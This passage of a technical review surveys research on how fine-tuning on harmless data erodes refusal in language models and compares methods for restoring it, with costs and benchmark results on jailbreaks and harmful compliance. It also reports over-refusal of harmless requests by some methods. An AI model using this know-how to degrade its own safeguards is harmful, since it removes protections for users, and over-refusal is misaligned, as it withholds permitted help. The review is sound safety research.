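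That conclusion depends on the rankings having found the least harmful examples, and there is good reason to doubt they did. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by several methods and took five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk. They then trained three chat models on each group with LoRA. With a good ranking, harmful compliance should fall from each group to the next. The gradient ranking from He and colleagues achieved this in one of six combinations of model and dataset, and the ranking from Guan and colleagues achieved it in none. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the group that He's method rated most dangerous led to the least harmful compliance of the five.

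Wang and colleagues propose their own way to rank training examples by risk. They train the aligned model once on harmful answers and, separately, give it more safety training. Subtracting the original weights from each result gives a "danger direction" and a "safety direction". An example is risky if the weight update it causes points more towards danger than towards safety. Models trained on the riskiest groups of examples complied with 30% to 80% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 14% for the least risky groups.

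Some harmless examples may well leave refusal nearly intact, and Guo and colleagues' methods may have failed to find them. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA, other harmful requests and ten times as many examples. They repeated the test with full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, where the least risky group gave 2.6%. But their learning rate was a tenth of Guo's, and even the riskiest group gave only 10.7%, so harsh enough training might still damage refusal whatever the data.

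Wang and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved along each direction during training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. An automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of this movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Similar drift appeared in all three models and on both datasets.

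The name "danger direction" may be slightly misleading. Both that direction and the drift come from supervised training on direct answers to requests, so some of their shared movement could reflect learning to answer plainly in a dataset's style rather than anything specifically harmful. The safety direction comes from a different procedure, preference training, which could partly explain why the drift has so little in common with it.

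### Safety data that resemble the task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusal is fragile when the examples used to train the model to refuse resemble the later fine-tuning task. On this view, a model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of data will overwrite what it learned when it is fine-tuned on new data from the same range.

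Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built aligned models themselves. They trained Llama 2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. These examples came from a pool of about 7,800 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. For each later task, they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the same number of the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples.

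In all eight comparisons on harmless tasks, the models given safety data similar to the task were less safe, by 3 to 10.3 percentage points. Each gap alone could be due to chance, given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied with the random seed, but the consistency suggests a real but small effect. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 similar safety examples had a harmful compliance rate of 44.7%, compared with 39.7% for the model with 5,000 dissimilar ones. Using all 7,800 examples lowered the rate to 32.3%, so the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. In three of the four comparisons on Alpaca with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, a random set did worse than the most similar one.

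The similarity of task examples to one another may matter more than their resemblance to harmful data. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and drew 100 examples at random from a cluster of requests for lists. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on them gave a harmful compliance rate of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data. They found a similar gap on Dolly. They think the model overfits to a uniform dataset and loses its earlier training. That would be a problem for companies, whose data are often uniform. But it is hard to reconcile with Paramkusham's results on law, where narrow training barely changed refusal.

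A company that fine-tunes a released model can't do much about the original safety data anyway. Somebody else chose them, usually in private.

### A path that curves towards refusal

Training on an unrelated task often weakens refusal, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with why this is surprising. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends strongly on only a few directions in the space of possible weights, though how separate those directions are from the ones used for other tasks is disputed. A random update to a model with n weights puts, on average, only d/n of its squared length into any particular set of d directions, which is about three parts in a billion for ten directions in a model with 3 billion weights. If training on an unrelated task acted like a random update, it would almost never affect refusal.

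Their proposed answer is that training can set off in a safe direction and then curve. The argument relies on Fisher information, a matrix F that records how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a small change Δθ, the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on safety prompts is about

**½ Δθᵀ F Δθ**

Suppose F has a sensitivity (eigenvalue) of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A move of 0.1 in the first direction carries a penalty of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same move in the second carries a penalty of 0.00005.

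Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, ∇g for the way that gradient changes as the weights move, and P for the operation that keeps only the part of a movement lying in the sensitive directions. The theory has three conditions:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. Each of the d most sensitive directions has an eigenvalue of at least λ, and all the remaining eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
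2. Training starts by missing those directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The path bends into them: ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where γ is a positive number that measures the strength of the bend.

After a training time t (roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights have moved by

**θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …**

The first term is the initial direction, which barely affects refusal under condition 2. The second is the bend, whose effect in the sensitive directions is at least γt²/2. The damage grows with the square of that effect, so it is at least about ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen, as long as the approximation holds. If condition 2 fails and training moves in the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows only with t², so doubling the time quadruples it.

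The law rests on some strong assumptions. The aligned model must match the ideal answers exactly at the start, although an appendix relaxes this. The weights must follow a smooth path, whereas real training takes noisy steps on small batches. "Damage" means a loss of probability on safe answers, which may not closely track harmful compliance. The law also covers only the beginning of training, and it can't hold for long, since harmful compliance in some of the experiments by Guo and colleagues was no higher after 5,000 examples than after 100.

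The proof also has a gap. It discards error terms that grow with t³, but for small t these can be larger than the t⁴ term it keeps. For example, at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. A more careful argument might close the gap, but the proof as written doesn't establish the law.

Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory. They estimated Fisher information for small Llama and Qwen chat models from 100 safe answers and found that it was concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far each weight change reached into those sensitive directions. With full training, the score separated harmful data, bad medical advice and risky financial advice from conversation summaries, maths and random Alpaca examples. But it didn't stand out for the 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues'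 method, the only dataset that was harmless in content but known to be damaging. Those examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness.

The fourth-power law itself is untested, because they didn't measure the bend γ, which would take a lot of computation, or check how damage grows with training time. LoRA training on maths or on conversation summaries left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10, marginally below where it started, although the paper describes some degradation as unavoidable. Full training on 100 maths problems left Llama less harmful than training on 100 random Alpaca examples (1.38 against 1.76), but it left Qwen more harmful (3.42 against 2.92). Training on maths may therefore be dangerous for one model and fairly safe for another, which would help reconcile He and colleagues' findings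 with the maths-trained Llama that still refused to help rob a bank.

### A break between recognising and refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They call this step "routing" and place it in the model's final layers. They measured the internals of the Llama version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after training it on 100 Alpaca examples.

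Guo and colleagues first used Fisher information, calculated separately for each block of weights, to measure sensitivity to weight changes. In the released model, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on refusals, compared with 27% on science questions. Extra safety training made refusal much less sensitive, reducing the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one block of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold in a matching experiment on science questions. They infer that harmless training makes the routing step fragile while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

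The loss of refusals could easily cause the rise in sensitivity, rather than the other way around. These Fisher values come from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks as refusal becomes more probable. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p, and Fisher information squares it. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the square falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. Successful safety training would therefore lower the measured sensitivity, and losing refusals would raise it again, even if sensitivity played no part in the loss. This can't fully explain the results, because sensitivity in the middle layers kept falling after the Alpaca training. But the rise in the final layer is weak evidence that sensitivity causes the loss of refusals.

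The researchers also read the model's intermediate states as if each were its final one, a technique called the logit lens. At every layer, they compared the highest score among a list of refusal tokens with the highest among a list of compliance tokens, and called the difference the refusal margin. In the aligned model, the refusal score became higher than the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This evidence is more persuasive because it suggests that fine-tuning had outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it. It also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a simple linear test can still detect harmfulness inside models that have stopped refusing.

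To look for causes, Guo and colleagues turned to activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to the aligned and fine-tuned models and stopped just before the first token of the answer. They then copied the aligned model's internal state after one layer into the fine-tuned model, let it finish the calculation, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

**recovered share = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)**

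Patching the final layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9%. Patching in the opposite direction turned the aligned model's margin negative.

The 96.9% is weak evidence that the damage is in the final layer, because a figure close to 100% is almost guaranteed there. After that layer, the model only rescales its internal state and converts it into token scores, so copying the state across copies nearly the whole decision, even if the damage lies entirely in the early layers. The results for earlier layers are more informative. The effect grew with depth there, which is at least consistent with a late change.

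The ease of recovery better supports the routing account. Ten safety examples restored refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and it's hard to see how so few could rebuild the model's knowledge of what is harmful. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. If sharpness causes the loss of refusal, this method should help. After 100 Alpaca examples, it lowered harmful compliance from 63.6% to 32.7% in the released Qwen model, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama. It also preserved more of both models' general knowledge, so it may have helped simply by changing them less.

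### Telling the explanations apart

Shallow alignment has the most direct support, because researchers changed the opening of an answer and found that this raised or lowered harmful compliance. It fits easily with disrupted routing, since shallow alignment concerns where in the answer refusal is decided and disrupted routing concerns where in the network. The patching experiment also looked only at the first token, where both explanations predict a change. Conflict and similarity concern the choice of data, so either could explain why some datasets disrupt the opening more than others.

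The gradient conflict and curvature explanations predict different effects at the start of training. If gradient conflict is the cause, the first updates already weaken refusal, and the drop in the probability of safe answers should grow with the square of training time. If curvature is the cause, the first updates are nearly harmless, and the drop should grow with the fourth power. Researchers could test this by training at a low learning rate, saving the model every few steps early on, and comparing the drop at each checkpoint. It's also possible that conflict explains the effect of the training examples that He and colleagues' method selects, while curvature explains the effect of the rest.

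Guo and colleagues believe ordinary drift is enough to weaken refusal, but that conclusion depends on how well the examples were ranked. Repeating their full-training test with the ranking by Wang and colleagues would help check it. If the 100 least risky examples still raised harmful compliance above 50%, choosing better data couldn't protect refusal under that recipe. If compliance stayed near zero, the choice of examples would again be the main explanation.

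Similarity and conflict are hard to separate because lists are common both among He and colleagues' high-scoring examples and in the damaging cluster that Hsiung and colleagues found. A fair comparison would need uniform datasets with low conflict scores and varied datasets with high scores.

Restoring weights is a more useful test of routing than restoring activations. If harmless training weakens refusal by changing the last few layers, then copying the aligned model's weights for only those layers into the fine-tuned model should bring back most refusals. Copying the same number of earlier layers should bring back far fewer.

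## What keeping a base and an aligned version involves and costs

A firm can copy aligned weights back into a fine-tuned model only if somebody has kept the aligned model. Keeping two versions may mean just storing two checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, until someone needs them for a repair, such as adding the difference between them to a damaged model. It may also mean holding a frozen reference model in memory while another model trains. At its most demanding, it means running two models together for every answer.

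Whoever hosts the models pays for storage, and whoever does the fine-tuning pays for the reference model, but only until training ends. Running two models together takes extra computation for every answer, so the expense grows with the number of users. The operator needs more hardware, and users may wait longer.

Somebody also has to produce an aligned version of each new base model. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) cites 11,776 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors for the reinforcement learning stage of Tulu 3 405B, a very large open model. Smaller models and simpler methods need much less computation. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO took 3 hours and 35 minutes. The tutoring firm does not pay for alignment training if it downloads a model that someone else has aligned.

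The firm can't pass on the cost of testing so easily. Suppose it has twenty fine-tuned models and the developer releases a safer aligned model. To benefit, the firm has to fine-tune all twenty again and retest them. Retesting on HEx-PHI alone would require generating and judging 20 × 330 = 6,600 answers, before any tests of over-refusal or teaching. LoRA adapters don't remove this work. The firm could attach an adapter trained on the old weights W to the new weights W′, but the result, W′ + BA, is a model that nobody has trained or tested.

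### Twenty customers

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per weight takes 16 GB, so keeping both a base and an aligned version takes 32 GB. A LoRA adapter is far smaller. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with seven weight matrices that an adapter can modify. At rank 16, an adapter for all seven adds 1,310,720 weights per layer, or about 42 million in total, which take 84 MB.

If each of twenty customers has its own fine-tuned model, the totals are:

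| What the firm stores | Total |
|---|---|
| A full fine-tuned copy for each customer | 320 GB |
| A separate pair of full models for each customer | 640 GB |
| A full copy for each customer and one shared aligned model | 336 GB |
| One shared aligned model and twenty adapters | 17.7 GB |

Separate pairs are rarely necessary. If all twenty models started from the same aligned model, they can share one copy of it, which adds only 16 GB. Adapters save so much storage because they replace the twenty full fine-tuned models, which take up most of the space.

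Even 640 GB is not much disk space, but the difference matters more in the memory of a graphics card, where a model must be loaded to answer quickly. The weights of five full models would fill an 80 GB card and leave no room for computation. The shared model and all twenty adapters would take up less than a quarter of the card's memory.

### Switching the adapter off

Because LoRA leaves the weights W frozen, switching the adapter off restores exactly the aligned model. A training method that needs a reference model can therefore run each batch once with the adapter on and once with it off. The second pass takes time, but it doesn't require another 16 GB of weights.

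This saving comes where a second copy would increase memory use by the largest proportion. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. A frozen copy adds 16 GB, an eighth of that. LoRA training needs little more than the 16 GB of frozen weights plus working memory, so a second copy could nearly double the memory required.

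Switching the adapter off recovers only the model that the adapter started from. If that was the aligned model, the firm still needs a separate 16 GB download for any method that uses the base model. The firm must also keep W and BA separate, because merging them and later subtracting BA can leave small rounding errors.

### Combining predictions at run time

Running two models together began partly as a way to avoid alignment training. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, gave large base models much of the behaviour of aligned ones without changing their weights. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Proxy tuning adjusts the large model's scores by the difference that alignment made to a small model:

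**p = softmax(s_large + s_small aligned − s_small base)**

Suppose a large base model gives "Sure" a score of 2 and "I", the start of a refusal, a score of 1. If these were the only options, it would start to refuse 27% of the time. The small aligned model's scores are 0 and 3, and the small base model's are 1.5 and 0.5. The adjusted scores are 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "Sure" and 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "I", so the chance of starting to refuse rises to 95%.

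Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to adjust the 70-billion-parameter base model. On a test that prompts models to continue hateful statements, the share of toxic answers fell from 67.4% to zero. Accuracy on school maths rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, well short of the 51.8% that Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model achieved. The small chat model also produced no toxic answers on its own, so the toxicity result shows that its avoidance of toxic answers carried over to the large model, but not that the combination was safer than the small model alone.

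Generating each token requires running three models. At 2 bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model and its two helpers take 168 GB, only 20% more than the 140 GB the large model takes alone. A firm with an 8-billion-parameter specialist and two helpers of the same size would need three times as much memory as the specialist alone.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, cut the cost by guiding only the first few tokens and by making the second version an adapter. Their target was jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, rather than erosion. They gave a model 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to select the answers that properly refused, and trained a LoRA adapter on those refusals to make a "safety expert". At each of the first few steps, the method considers only tokens that both versions rank highly, and gives each one the value

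**p + α(p′ − p)**

where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's. The method then rescales the values so that they add up to 1. Setting α to 0 leaves the original model in charge, 1 puts the expert in charge, and a higher value exaggerates the difference between them. After these few tokens, the original model continues alone.

Xu and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, which is plausible because guiding two tokens of a 200-token answer takes only two extra steps and a second reading of the prompt. Guiding so few tokens also suits shallow alignment. But the method relies on the model still refusing undisguised harmful requests, because its expert is trained on those refusals. A specialist that has stopped refusing would supply few of them.

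In Nudging, a method by Fei and colleagues, a large base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold such as 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method builds on the finding by Lin and colleagues that alignment changes relatively few tokens. Fei and colleagues found that base models tend to be uncertain at exactly those tokens. The small model wrote only about 10% of the output, and with its intermediate results cached, the method added about 15% to the running time. On eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model guided by a 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 57.9, slightly more than the large chat model's 56.7.

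Uncertainty may be a poor signal for when to switch from a fine-tuned specialist to the aligned model. If training has made the specialist confident in a harmful answer, its probabilities stay above the threshold and the aligned model is never used.

### AlignBeam

Proxy tuning and SafeDecoding combine scores token by token, so the models have to share a vocabulary. That would prevent a firm with a medical model built on Llama from borrowing refusals from a Qwen model. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) removed this restriction in AlignBeam, which they released in June 2026. It pairs a specialist with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter aligned model that they call the anchor, and works as follows:

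1. Both models read the request and predict the first token.
2. AlignBeam turns the anchor's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks up each piece in the specialist's vocabulary. By default, it drops any piece that the specialist would split into several tokens.
3. It averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens. If the anchor gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and the specialist gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55. If they give "Sure" 0.02 and 0.6, the average is 0.31. A refusal is now the more likely opening.
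4. The three most likely tokens start three candidate answers, and AlignBeam extends each one to about six tokens by the same mixing.
5. The specialist completes all three answers alone. The 3-billion-parameter model then scores them for harm, and AlignBeam returns the safest.

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialists and a base model that shared no vocabulary with the anchor. The slowdown is how many times longer an answer took than with the same model alone.

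| Model | Refusals on AdvBench | Refusals on HarmBench | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 4.9× |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 6.5× |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 6.6× |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 5.1× |

The maths model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with six it apologised and then answered the harmful request. These figures come from matching phrases such as "I cannot", but a language model that judged the content of the answers also found large gains. It rated 35.3% of the medical model's HarmBench answers safe without AlignBeam and 88.6% with it.

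Most of the delay comes from generating three complete answers rather than from consulting the anchor. With a single candidate and no judging, the method takes about twice as long as normal generation and keeps around 80% of the safety gain. The extra memory is moderate, since the anchor also does the judging and adds about 6 GB to the 16 GB used by an 8-billion-parameter specialist.

AlignBeam also makes models refuse more harmless requests. With the Llama base model, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and from 10% to 26% on another 100 harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues also report a rise from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest as over-refusal. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers 450 prompts, the size of the full test, which includes 200 unsafe prompts (44%) that a model should refuse.

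They found that the specialists' task scores fell by only 0.4 points, but they measured this with a single candidate and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, not with the settings used for the table. The medical model scored just 13.1% on multiple-choice questions to begin with, which is worse than guessing, so the method had little skill to damage. The maths result, a fall from 77.0% to 76.6%, is more convincing.

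Much of the headline gain comes from models that never had strong refusals. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, and Chawla and colleagues describe the maths model as having had no safety training. A smaller experiment, closer to alignment erosion, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter trained on conversations about wealth management. The share of safe answers on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests, was 83.6% for the aligned model and 75.7% for the fine-tuned one. AlignBeam raised the fine-tuned model's share to 85.0%.

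On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, however, AlignBeam lowered the fine-tuned model's share of safe answers from 81.4% to 62.9%. The combined system also refused 53 of the 100 harmless requests. Adding a small model's refusals may therefore not be worthwhile when the fine-tuned model has kept most of its own.

### The trouble with guides

Choosing the second model is difficult. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging with nine models and found that the benefit varied sharply from pair to pair. On XSTest, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 90% when guided by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 47% when guided by a slightly larger Qwen model. The same two pairs scored only 10% and 2% on a subset of 100 prompts, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse. The paper's own method, BlendIn,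 mixes the two models' probabilities instead of having the guide override the base model, but it improved scores on the full tests by at most two points.

Gan and colleagues conclude that an operator has to test each pair before deployment, which adds to the cost of testing. A firm with twenty specialists and three possible guides has sixty possible pairs, and it has to retest a pair whenever either model in it changes.

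A guide can also damage the specialist's own skill. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) used BlendIn to guide Mathstral, a maths model from Mistral. With one Qwen model as the guide, accuracy on school maths fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The maths was often fine, since 84.8% of the outputs marked wrong contained the right answer. The guide had made Mathstral keep writing after it had answered, and the scoring program took a later number as the answer. With three other guides, accuracy fell only to about 76%.

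The time that run-time pairing takes depends heavily on the implementation. On a model specialised in code, Gan and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging, whereas Fei and colleagues reported 15% for Nudging. Gan's version called the guide about 31 times per answer through a separate server, while the 15% figure assumes that both models reuse earlier computation. Chawla and colleagues found that proxy tuning took 4.9 to 5.4 times the normal time, but they ran it with three candidate answers, as AlignBeam does. Proxy tuning needs only one, so this probably overstates the slowdown.

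Consulting the guide less often reduces the slowdown. Gan and colleagues propose CREST, which checks the specialist's internal state for signs of harm after the specialist has written a short opening. If CREST finds none, the specialist continues alone. Otherwise, CREST takes a "safety direction" from the guide's internal state, translates it into the specialist's, and adds it for the next 50 tokens. The slowdown was 1.3 times, though both models still had to be kept in memory. The safety gains were small. The share of insecure programs from the code model fell from 18% to 14%, and the share of safe answers from the maths model rose from 92% to 96%.

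### Why anyone would keep them apart

The best justification for keeping safety separate, despite these costs, is that a firm can update it without changing the specialist. When researchers discover a new kind of jailbreak, a firm with one aligned model shared by twenty specialists can replace that one model, whereas it would have to retrain all twenty if refusal were part of each specialist's own weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, call retraining and redeploying a complete model for each new threat highly impractical. A separate safety model also helps a firm that bought its specialist and has neither the training data nor the equipment to realign it.

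Keeping the two versions separate also means an operator could adjust safety by changing a single number, relying more on the aligned model for children than for adult researchers. An earlier method, decoding-time realignment, does this by mixing the scores of an aligned model and its reference model at every token. According to Zhu and colleagues, it roughly doubles the time and memory needed.

Chawla and colleagues go further and argue that alignment need not be in a model's weights, because a separate model can supply it at run time. Their results on disguised requests are a reason for caution. The separate model guides only the first few tokens, so it can't correct a specialist that goes wrong later. The replacement argument also assumes that a new safety model will work with all twenty specialists, which is doubtful without testing, given the experiments with different guides.

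### Two behaviours in one network

A LoRA adapter lets one stored model act as two, but it doesn't let one computation produce both answers. The adapter changes the results of nearly every layer, so getting both sets of scores means running the whole network twice. Krishna and colleagues, at Apple, avoided most of that work by leaving the main network alone and adding a small safety part that reads its internal states. The combined system predicts the next token with

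**softmax(λ z_main + (1 − λ) z_safety)**

where the z terms are the two parts' scores. Setting λ to 1 gives the main network's normal behaviour, and lowering it gives the safety part more influence.

The safety part has two main designs. One is a small network that runs beside the main one and reads from every layer. The other is a copy of only the main network's last two layers, with safety training applied to the copy. The main network runs the earlier layers once, and each copied layer adds about 3% to the computation.

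Another small network can operate the switch by classifying each request as safe or unsafe. The safety part takes over only for unsafe requests. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without specific safety training, and compared it with ordinary safety training through LoRA. StrongREJECT here measures harmfulness, so a lower score is safer, but on JailbreakBench a higher score is safer.

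| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 | none |
| Safety training through LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 | none |
| Switched miniature network | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 | under 2% |
| Switched copy of last two layers | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 | under 8% |

The miniature network was at least as safe as LoRA training and reduced general ability less. It did much worse without the classifier. Its best setting then cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, and giving it more control quickly damaged conversation. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the classifier. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the unprotected main network answers it. That would matter less if the main network were an aligned model that still refused most harmful requests.

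These overheads count arithmetic operations, whereas the AlignBeam figures are measured times, so an 8% overhead and AlignBeam's fivefold slowdown aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in measurement. The classifier also needs much less computation than a separate filter. For Qwen2.5-7B, a filter the same size as the main model would have doubled the computation, and the classifier separated safe from unsafe requests slightly better than that filter did.

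Zhu and colleagues put their switchable part at the opposite end of the network. They copied the bottom layer, set the copy to pass its input through unchanged at first, and trained only the copy. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this layer adapter had 222 million weights and took 50 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for LoRA. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the model with the adapter scored 45.1, compared with 45.5 for full DPO training and 8.3 for the starting model. But they were training for generally preferred answers, so these results provide little evidence about refusal.

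Because the adapter changes the first layer's output, every later layer has to process both versions, and the two sets of scores are combined only at the end. The system stores one copy of the weights, but it needs twice as much space for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, that cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or roughly 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Fifty such conversations at once would need about 105 GB of cache instead of 52 GB, an increase far larger than the 16 GB that a second copy of the weights would take. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may produce fewer answers in a given time as a result.

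Both designs keep the main network fixed while training the safety part to work with it. If a customer's fine-tuning then changes the main network, the safety part receives different signals from those it was trained on. A firm could train the safety part after the specialist is finished, but then each of its twenty customers might need its own safety part.

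## Restoring alignment by adding or averaging weights

A firm with two versions of a model can also combine them once, before deployment. If both versions have the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so the firm can add, subtract or average the weights. This produces one ordinary model, so the firm doesn't have to run both versions.

Most of these methods use the weight difference between the aligned model and its base model:

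**D = θ_aligned − θ_base**

If a weight is 1.00 in the base model and 1.30 in the aligned one, its difference is 0.30. The differences for all the weights, together called D, contain every change that alignment training made, including whatever makes the model refuse. A firm can train the base model, which has no trained refusals to lose, on its own task and then add D to the resulting weights.

### Moving alignment into another language

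An early use of this idea was to give a chat model a new language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, and then on about 80,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4. Finally they added the difference between Meta's chat model and its base model:

**θ_new = θ_tuned base + (θ_aligned − θ_base)**

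If the Chinese training moves the example weight from 1.00 to 1.10, its final value is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40.

They tested safety with 1,400 Chinese prompts in seven categories, such as insults and crime, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The unsafe rates below are averages over the categories.

| Version of Llama 2 13B | Instruction score (out of 10) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained on Chinese | 6.13 | 21.4% |
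| The same model plus the weight difference | 7.37 | 3.4% |
| Chat model trained on the same Chinese data | 6.46 | 7.9% |

The fall from 21.4% to 3.4% shows that adding the difference transfers safe behaviour, but not that it restores lost refusals, because the Chinese model started from a base model rather than an aligned one. Training the base model and adding the difference also gave safer answers than training the chat model directly, which resulted in 7.9%. This is the better comparison for a firm choosing between the two methods. However, the training used billions of tokens of Chinese, far more than most companies use for fine-tuning, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

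When Huang and colleagues added the full difference to another Chinese model, it answered more than half of the safety prompts in English. Halving the difference fixed this and kept unsafe answers below 1%. But in a version of that model without the instruction training, halving the difference raised unsafe answers from 0.7% to 16.2%. The right strength seems to depend on what else the model has learned.

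Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, gave each change its own strength:

**θ_new = θ_base + α(θ_tuned base − θ_base) + β(θ_aligned − θ_base)**

With α and β both at 1, this is the Chat Vector sum. Fleshman and Van Durme found that setting both to 0.5 worked well across models, which gives the example weight a value of 1.00 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 1.20. At that setting the base weights cancel out, and the result is the average of the tuned base model (1.10) and the aligned model (1.30). They trained Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral models on unlabelled text such as news articles. The combined models answered questions about the new material better and did at least as well as the original aligned models on unrelated questions. The experiments did not measure refusal.

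Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call the same difference an "instruction residual". Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of recent news cut its strict score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as writing more than 400 words, from 35.3% to 22.6%. When they trained the base model on the same news and then added the difference, the resulting model scored 37.5%. On school maths it scored 73.2% by a lenient count, close to the aligned model's original 75.1%. By a strict count that also depends on format, it scored only 49.5%, compared with 75.0% originally, so even the ability to follow instructions didn't fully return. None of their nine benchmarks tests refusal.

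The difference can also be transferred from one release of a model to another. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took it from Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. This raised accuracy on IFEval by 46.9%, and the resulting model outperformed Meta's own aligned Llama 3.1. Developers could avoid a lot of alignment training with this method, but this result, too, is evidence about following instructions.

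### The same sum from the other side

Shadow-FT starts from the aligned model and adds what the base model learned from the task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, write it as

**θ_new = θ_aligned + (θ_tuned base − θ_base)**

For the example weight, that is 1.30 + 0.10 = 1.40, the same result as Chat Vector. Both formulas equal (tuned base) + (aligned) − (base), with the terms in a different order.

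The two methods differ in purpose and in the training they involve. Huang and colleagues wanted to give chat ability to a model that had had heavy language training. Wu and colleagues wanted to teach an aligned model a task from about 2,000 examples, and had found that training the model directly often made it worse.

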